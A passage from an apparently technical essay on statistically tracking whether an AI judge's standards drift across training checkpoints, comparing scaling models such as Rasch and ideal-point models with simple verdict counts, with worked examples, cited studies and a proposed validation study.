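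Even a line fitted to the whole pool explained less than 8% of the variation in the gap across proposals. For Qwen, this is weak evidence about order, because most of the variation is noise, which no formula can explain. When the judges scored the pool a second time, Qwen's gaps on individual proposals correlated with the first set at only 0.25. For Gemma, the correlation was 0.81, so the line missed a stable pattern.

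Mistral's loss of resolution persisted at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1, but it depended on the prompt and the task as well as the weights. Paraphrasing the instructions raised the standard deviation of the newer version's anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, compared with 0.94 for the older version. On code review, the newer version used the scale normally, and its most common score made up only 31% of its scores.

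Some of the paper's evidence conflicts with its subtitle, *The Instrument Changed, Not the Standard*. An AI coder compared the reasons that the older and newer versions of each model gave for their scores on each proposal. Where a score had moved by at least a point, the substance of the assessment was unchanged in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. So for Gemma and Mistral, most of these changes came with different criticisms. This evidence is exploratory and comes from a single coder that nobody had checked against human coders.

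All three pairs are released versions, not checkpoints of one run, and Gemma 4 is also a larger model than Gemma 3. Neighbouring checkpoints will usually differ less, so the sizes of these shifts are a poor guide to the sizes to expect between them. The same kinds of change could still occur within a run, especially when a new stage of training begins.

### What one ideal point can represent

A one-dimensional ideal point comes closest to representing a change of origin. But a change of origin adds the same amount to α + βθ for every item, whereas a move by the judge adds an amount proportional to β. Items with a negative β tell them apart. Take the lock-pick reply from earlier (α = −0.4, β = 1.2) and a refusal to explain lock picks with the opposite parameters, both put to a checkpoint at θ = 0.5:

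| | Chance of approving the explanation | Chance of approving the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 58% | 42% |
| Judge moves 0.5 towards permissive | 79% | 21% |
| Judge says yes more readily (0.6 added to every item) | 79% | 66% |

The last two rows are identical if we look only at the explanation. A test set therefore needs both kinds of item. Otherwise, a judge that has only become more likely to say yes will appear to have become more permissive.

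A single ideal point can't represent a change of order. If the outside judges also differ in the same pattern, a second dimension can capture the change. If the change affects only a few items, it appears as differential item functioning.

Loss of resolution is the most dangerous of the three because the ideal-point model still produces a position estimate. Suppose a laboratory uses a cut-off to turn scores into verdicts, and the judge now gives 93% of replies the same score. If that score is above the cut-off, the judge approves nearly everything and appears extremely permissive, while a score below it makes the judge appear extremely strict.

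Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge first, with about 200 calls on anchors. If more than half of the scores are identical, the laboratory shouldn't use the new judge. If rank agreement between the old and new versions is lower than each version's agreement with itself, the laboratory should rescore its old cases or keep the old judge. If only the accept-or-reject decisions have changed, and they differ on more than 10% of anchors, recalibration may be enough. Zhang and Yang set these thresholds after seeing some of their data, and have since tested the diagnosis on only two more pairs.

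### Residual checks

A laboratory can also ask how well the fitted position predicts the verdicts. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, do this for panels of judges that choose between texts A and B. In their model, the log-odds that judge j prefers A on item i under condition c are

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + error.

Here qᵢ is the panel's shared preference on item i, bⱼ is judge j's general lean, and aⱼ is how strongly judge j follows the panel. A condition c, such as swapping the texts, shifts every judge by δ_c and judge j by a further κⱼ_c. To check one judge, Ba and colleagues estimate qᵢ from the other judges, predict that judge's answer, and compare the prediction with the actual answer.

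The check was designed to find unreliable panel decisions, but it could also suit a lineage of checkpoints. Each checkpoint would count as a judge, and qᵢ would come only from the frozen outside judges. For approve-or-reject verdicts, a change in b would then indicate a change of origin, and a fall in a would indicate a loss of resolution. If the predictions for a checkpoint get worse even after the laboratory has re-estimated a and b, the order has probably changed.

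For a group of items, the standardised residual is

(approvals observed − approvals predicted) / √(sum of p(1 − p)),

where p is the predicted probability of approval for each item. Suppose the model gives each of 40 replies about copyright a 50% chance of approval, and the checkpoint approves 30. The residual is (30 − 20)/√10, or 3.2, which is unlikely to be chance unless errors within the group are correlated. The laboratory should calculate the same residual for the earlier checkpoint too. If it was also 3.2, the judge has treated copyright differently all along, and the residual isn't evidence of drift.

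### Showing that a judge has not moved

A nonsignificant result doesn't show that a judge stayed still, because the test may have been too weak to detect a move. In an *equivalence test*, the laboratory states in advance the largest move it would consider harmless, and it can claim there was no meaningful drift only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

With a standard error of 0.125, this interval extends 0.21 on either side of the estimate. A laboratory that set its margin at 0.2 could not pass even if the estimated move were zero. For an 80% chance of passing when the judge hasn't moved, the margin must be at least 2.9 standard errors, or 0.37. With 800 items instead of 200, a margin of 0.18 is enough.

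Zhang and Yang use such tests to report which effects they can rule out. They gave both versions of a judge the same facts about each proposal to check whether the gap arose because one version knew more. The facts narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06 standard deviations, and the test excluded effects of 0.143 or more. A smaller experiment with Mistral supplied a list of defects and could exclude only effects above 0.427, a bound they call inconclusive. They calculated these margins from the data, so they describe them as limits on the effect, not as proof of equivalence.

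### Comparing many checkpoints

Twenty checkpoints give 19 comparisons between neighbours and 190 between all pairs. Even if the judge never moves, tests at the 5% level will produce about one false alarm among the neighbours and nine or ten among all the pairs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with 0.05 × k/m, and accepts every result up to the last one below its threshold. Zhang and Yang applied it to 11 tests. Gemma's shift on the anchors had a p-value of 0.045, which would pass as a single test, but as the third smallest of 11 it had to be below 0.014, so they call its direction only suggestive. The shifts for Qwen and Mistral passed easily.

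The procedure's usual guarantee covers tests that are independent or positively related. Neighbouring comparisons in a lineage are often negatively related, because an error that places one checkpoint too high exaggerates the rise before it and the fall after it. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests is stricter but works however the tests are related. With a standard error of 0.125, this correction raises the smallest move detectable with 80% power from 0.35 for a single test to 0.48 for 19 tests and 0.56 for 190. If the laboratory decides in advance to test only the total change over each of three training stages, the smallest detectable move is 0.41, but it may miss a move that reverses within a stage.

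## What scaling adds to simple counts of verdicts

A laboratory could count approvals instead of fitting a statistical model. If every checkpoint judges the same 300 replies under the same prompt, the approval rate orders the checkpoints from strict to permissive, and anyone can check the arithmetic. A scaling model adds assumptions about curves, priors and anchors, any of which may be wrong, so it is fair to ask what the model offers that a count doesn't.

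### When the total is enough

Under the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination, the number of approvals contains all the information that the verdicts provide about a judge's position, θ. Suppose two replies have β = 1 and intercepts of 1 and −1, and a judge approves exactly one of them. With the logistic curve, the odds that it approved the first rather than the second are exp(1 + θ)/exp(−1 + θ). The θ cancels, leaving odds of e², or a probability of 0.88, for any value of θ. Knowing which reply the judge approved therefore adds no information about its position. Statisticians call the total a *sufficient statistic* for θ.

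Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, proves that the total keeps all the information only with the logistic curve. With the normal curve Φ, the probability in the example is 0.966 for a judge at θ = 0 and 0.977 for one at θ = 1, so the total loses a little information, but hardly enough to matter.

Unequal discrimination matters more. In the logistic model, the sufficient statistic is then the sum of the β values of the approved items, and this can reverse an order:

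| | β | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| Replies 2, 3 and 4 | 0.5 each | no to all | yes to all |
| Approvals | | 1 | 3 |
| Sum of β over approved replies | | 2.0 | 1.5 |

B is more permissive by the count, but with all the intercepts at zero, the model puts A at 0.21 and B at −0.21. This reversal comes from an example with only four items and very different β values. Over hundreds of items, the two totals will usually give nearly the same order.

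The laboratory also doesn't need a model to handle items with a negative β, such as refusals to explain lock picks. It can count each rejected refusal as a permissive verdict and add it to the approved explanations. This total is a *coded count*, the baseline that a scaling model has to improve on.

### An audit in which the averages sufficed

The best evidence for the sceptic comes from AI essay graders. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before the main data collection, then had 12 judges from four providers score 977 Brazilian essays three times each. Eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays, but the twelfth did not because its provider had withdrawn it mid-study.

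On the Brazilian scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human reference scores and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Someone choosing a judge by its correlation would have missed this difference in severity, which a simple average of the scores shows.

Averages also showed that all five version changes in the study shifted severity by more than chance. Amazon's Nova Lite became 125 points more lenient, for example, and Claude Opus 19 points harsher. Sunkavalli calculated that a paired t-test on 20 rescored essays would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the Opus shift would require about 100 essays.

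The audit's finding on *halo*, the tendency of one overall impression to affect every sub-score, is less settled. The planned comparison, which suggested that AI judges showed at least as much halo as trained human raters, used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When Sunkavalli matched the essays and criteria, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call roughly halved the halo, which is a reason to put each item to an AI judge in its own session.

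Sunkavalli also fitted a Rasch-type model with two programs. Both gave the same ranking of judges by severity as the raw averages. Sunkavalli writes that the model is convenient but not necessary when every judge scores every essay.

That agreement was almost guaranteed, because a Rasch-type model assumes that all essays discriminate equally between judges, so on a complete grid its severity ranking has to match the ranking by totals. The audit confirms the sufficiency argument on real data, but it can't show whether a model with unequal discriminations would have ranked the judges differently.

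Neither method produced severity estimates that carried over from one set of essays to another. Between the Brazilian and the English essays, the judges' severity shifted by between −0.84 and +0.42 standard deviations of the human scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the harshest of the 12 judges on the Brazilian essays but only the sixth harshest of 11 on the English ones. Language, essay type and marking scheme all differed between the two sets, but changing the marking scheme alone could shift severity nearly as much. When Sunkavalli asked for one overall score instead of five sub-scores on the same Brazilian essays, severity shifted by between −0.79 and +0.41. A laboratory therefore has to measure a judge's severity again on each new kind of item, whether it reports a count or a θ.

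### Separating the rater from the text

Sunkavalli's model belongs to a family called *many-facet Rasch models*, which testing organisations use when a score depends on who marks the work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, write it as

log(Pₖ/Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − δᵢ − ρⱼ − τⱼₖ,

where Pₖ is the probability that rater j gives text n a score of k on criterion i. Here θₙ is the quality of the text, δᵢ is how hard it is to score well on the criterion, ρⱼ is the rater's severity, and τⱼₖ is how reluctant the rater is to go from k − 1 to k. If ρⱼ rises by 0.5, the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores fall by 39% on every text and criterion. For an AI judge in training, ρ is the quantity to follow from checkpoint to checkpoint. The τ values can show whether a checkpoint has begun to crowd its scores into the middle.

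Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish applied the model to 6,312 ratings that 15 people gave to news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models. T5 had the highest raw average among the language models. After adjustment for rater effects, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than every other source, including the people who wrote summaries.

The paper concludes that raw averages misrepresent the models' relative standing, but its data make that doubtful. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they saw, so a harsh rater lowered every source's scores alike and should hardly have affected the ranking. The paper also fits a separate statistical model to each source, and separate fits have no common zero unless something ties them together. It calls its results a proof of concept.

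Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, offer a better template for a lineage. They had nine language models answer ten questions about each social media comment in a set, such as whether the comment was insulting or called for violence. They fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human raters, and used the models' answers to estimate only the models' severities and their use of the answer scale. All nine flagged hateful content more readily than the median person.

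They then added a term for each pairing of a model and a question, and 30 of the 90 terms differed significantly from zero. The models were more likely to label a comment "hate speech" than their overall severity predicted, and generally less likely to agree that it dehumanised people or called for genocide. A table of approval rates by question would also show such differences, but not how far each rate should move when only severity changes. If a laboratory replaces the nine models with checkpoints, a pairing term that changes during training is a sign of differential item functioning.

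### Where the count breaks down

Approval counts aren't comparable when checkpoints don't all judge the same items. A judge at θ = 0 would approve half of a set of items with β = 1 and cut points spread evenly from −2 to 2. If the laboratory then removed the mildest third of the replies, the approval rate would fall to about 30%, although the judge hadn't moved. A model with known item parameters would still estimate its position as 0.

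Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, measured this effect in simulations. When every system took every test, simple averages ranked the systems perfectly. In a simulation of eight security products, each product faced only some of six kinds of attack, and the correlation between the average-score ranking and the true one fell to 0.81. An item-response model recovered the true ranking. This is close to a best case for scaling, because Kang made a weak product face only easy attacks and generated the data from the same kind of model used to analyse it.

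The sceptic can reply by counting verdicts only on the items that every checkpoint has judged, which works as long as enough of those items remain. After several rounds of replacing items there may be none left, and the laboratory then needs calibrated items to connect the early checkpoints with the late ones.

Scaling also predicts individual verdicts, which a count can't do, so comparing those predictions with the actual verdicts can distinguish two checkpoints with equal counts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports using item-response methods to detect unannounced changes to a model.

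The claim that scaling gives more accurate error bars is weaker. A count also has a standard error, and it can be bootstrapped over items just as well. The scaling model's advantage is that it can carry uncertainty about the items into the estimated position, but only if there are enough judges to estimate the items at all. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, 2026) point out that AI data often differ from the human testing data for which the standard estimators were built. According to *Model or Scaffold?* (2026), they found that 30 test-takers were too few to recover item parameters well, and they advise researchers to simulate data from their own fitted model to see what it can recover.

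### Ability across pretraining checkpoints

The study by Hofmann and colleagues shows most clearly how much scaling helps when items differ in information. It followed six language models through pretraining and compared three ways of scoring a checkpoint: accuracy on random items, an item-response score on random items, and an item-response score on items chosen for that checkpoint. For the last method, a program picked each new item for its Fisher information at the current estimate of the checkpoint's ability.

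| | Accuracy, random items | Item-response score, random items | Item-response score, chosen items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicted rank, 10 items | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Error in predicted rank, 500 items | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Noise between checkpoints, 10 items | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Noise between checkpoints, 500 items | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The rank error measures how well a score on one benchmark predicts a model's rank on another that tests the same ability. Item-response scoring reduced this error a lot with ten items but only slightly with 500. With 500 random items, it was slightly noisier than plain accuracy. Choosing the items instead of sampling them at random cut the noise in half and kept the scale sensitive for longer. Over the last 30% of one model's training, accuracy on a commonsense benchmark did not rise steadily, while the estimated ability kept rising.

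A laboratory can calibrate its items on outside judges in the same way, leaving out any judges related to its own model, as Hofmann and colleagues did. But the method is limited at the ends of the scale, because items that no outside model answers correctly all look equally hard, and replies that every outside judge rejects would all look equally extreme.

Their measure of noise doesn't transfer to value drift. It divides the sum of all the ups and downs by the net change from the first checkpoint to the last, which makes sense for an ability that should keep rising. But a judge that became stricter and then returned to its old position would score as extremely noisy, even if both moves were real.

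In an ability test, low discrimination often points to a wrong answer key, and the chosen sets of 100 items contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random sets. On contestable items, low discrimination may instead mean that the item depends on a different standard, so a program that avoids such items could miss a change in that standard. Choosing items separately for each checkpoint would also leave few shared anchors for detecting an instrument change. For both reasons, one fixed set of items is safer for an AI judge.

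### A hypothetical study

Nobody has run the following study. A laboratory trains an AI judge three times from the same base model, changing only the random seed. Each run goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The laboratory saves five checkpoints per stage, most early in the stage and the last at its end. It also assembles 40 frozen outside judges that are unrelated to the base model and come from many developers.

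| | Judges | Items | Calls per item | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | 3 × 15 = 45 | 300 | 2 | 27,000 |
| Outside judges | 40 | 300 | 2 | 24,000 |

At the price per call in Sunkavalli's audit, about $460 for 110,571 calls, the 51,000 verdicts would cost roughly $210.

All 300 items are anchors, and the laboratory keeps them out of the training data. They cover five subjects: lock picking, medicine, politics, copyright and criticism of a user's work. For each subject, 30 replies do what the user asked and 30 refuse. Every call starts a new session and uses the same prompt and the same nonzero temperature.

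The model for judge j and item i is

Φ⁻¹(probability of a yes) = αᵢ + βᵢθⱼ + cⱼ + uᵢⱼ.

The new term cⱼ is judge j's tendency to say yes regardless of the reply. The term uᵢⱼ is a quirk specific to judge j on item i. It is the same in both calls, so the second call doesn't count as independent evidence. Including equal numbers of refusals and helpful replies allows θ and c to be estimated separately.

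The analysis has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the outside judges alone, with strict judge Q at θ = −1, permissive judge P at θ = 1, and c = 0 for both.
2. Simulate new verdicts from the fitted model, refit it, and compare the recovered values with the ones that generated the data, as *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* does for AI graders.
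3. Estimate θ and c for each checkpoint separately, so that no choice of Δ affects the path. Repeat this for 200 posterior draws of the item parameters to carry over their uncertainty.
4. Report the coded count next to every position.

The second step could rule out the full model, because 40 judges are not many more than the 30 that proved too few. If the simulation recovers the positions poorly, the laboratory should give every β the same size, positive for helpful replies and negative for refusals. On a complete grid, the positions will then follow almost the same order as the coded count.

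The laboratory decides in advance to test the net change over each stage of each run, which makes nine comparisons. Testing again after every new verdict would produce too many false alarms. In *Who Drifted*, Li found that a standard test repeated this way raised a false alarm in 75% of streams where nothing had changed.

With β values of about 1 and well-spread cut points, nine corrected comparisons could detect a move of about 0.46 with 80% power. The laboratory classifies each result as follows:

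| Conclusion | What the verdicts have to show |
|---|---|
| Drift | θ changes by more than the corrected margin of error. The last two checkpoints of the stage both show the change, and all five subjects imply a similar move. |
| Instrument change | c changes by more than its own margin of error, or the checkpoint's verdicts no longer follow the outside judges' scale. |
| Neither | No change in θ or c exceeds its margin of error, or a change disappears by the next checkpoint. |

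If both θ and c change in the same stage, the laboratory reports both changes. If only the copyright items imply a move, it reports a change of standards on copyright rather than a general drift. If the result is "neither", the laboratory can claim stability only if the change in θ also passes an equivalence test with a margin of 0.4.

### A planted shift

Before trusting any of these conclusions, the laboratory should check that the method can find a shift of known size. It can do this with the existing verdicts from the outside judges. Their weights are frozen, so the first and second calls to the same judge form a "before" and "after" pair with no real shift between them. There are 38 such pairs, excluding P and Q, which define the scale. The laboratory removes each judge from the calibration before testing it.

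It then adds an artificial shift of 0.5 towards permissive to the second calls. For each item, the model gives the probability of a yes before the shift, p, and after it, p′. If the probability rises, the laboratory changes each no to a yes with probability (p′ − p)/(1 − p). If it falls, the laboratory changes each yes to a no with probability (p − p′)/p. For example, the chance that a judge at θ = 0.5 with no quirks approves the lock-pick explanation (α = −0.4, β = 1.2) should rise from 58% to 79%, so about half of the rejections become approvals. For the matching refusal, about half of the approvals become rejections.

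The laboratory runs three versions of the test and sets the pass marks beforehand:

- **No change.** The method should report drift in at most one of the 38 pairs.
- **A shift of 0.5 in θ.** The estimates should average between 0.4 and 0.6, and the method should report drift in at least 30 pairs.
- **A rise of 0.5 in c.** The method should report an instrument change, and no drift, in at least 30 pairs.

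This test is easier than tracking a real lineage, because a frozen judge's quirks stay the same and cancel out, while quirks can change between checkpoints. The laboratory should therefore also insert the shift into its own runs. A colleague picks a checkpoint and alters the verdicts from that point on without telling the analysts which one, and they compare the altered run with the original.

The laboratory should put the coded count through the same tests. On the complete grid, the count may well detect the planted shift as often as the model does, in which case the laboratory could track its judge by counting. The laboratory then deletes the mildest third of the helpful replies from the "after" verdicts and repeats the comparison. The count should now show a stricter judge even where the judge has not changed. If the model's positions stay where they were, scaling is worth the extra effort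 for any lineage whose items will change.
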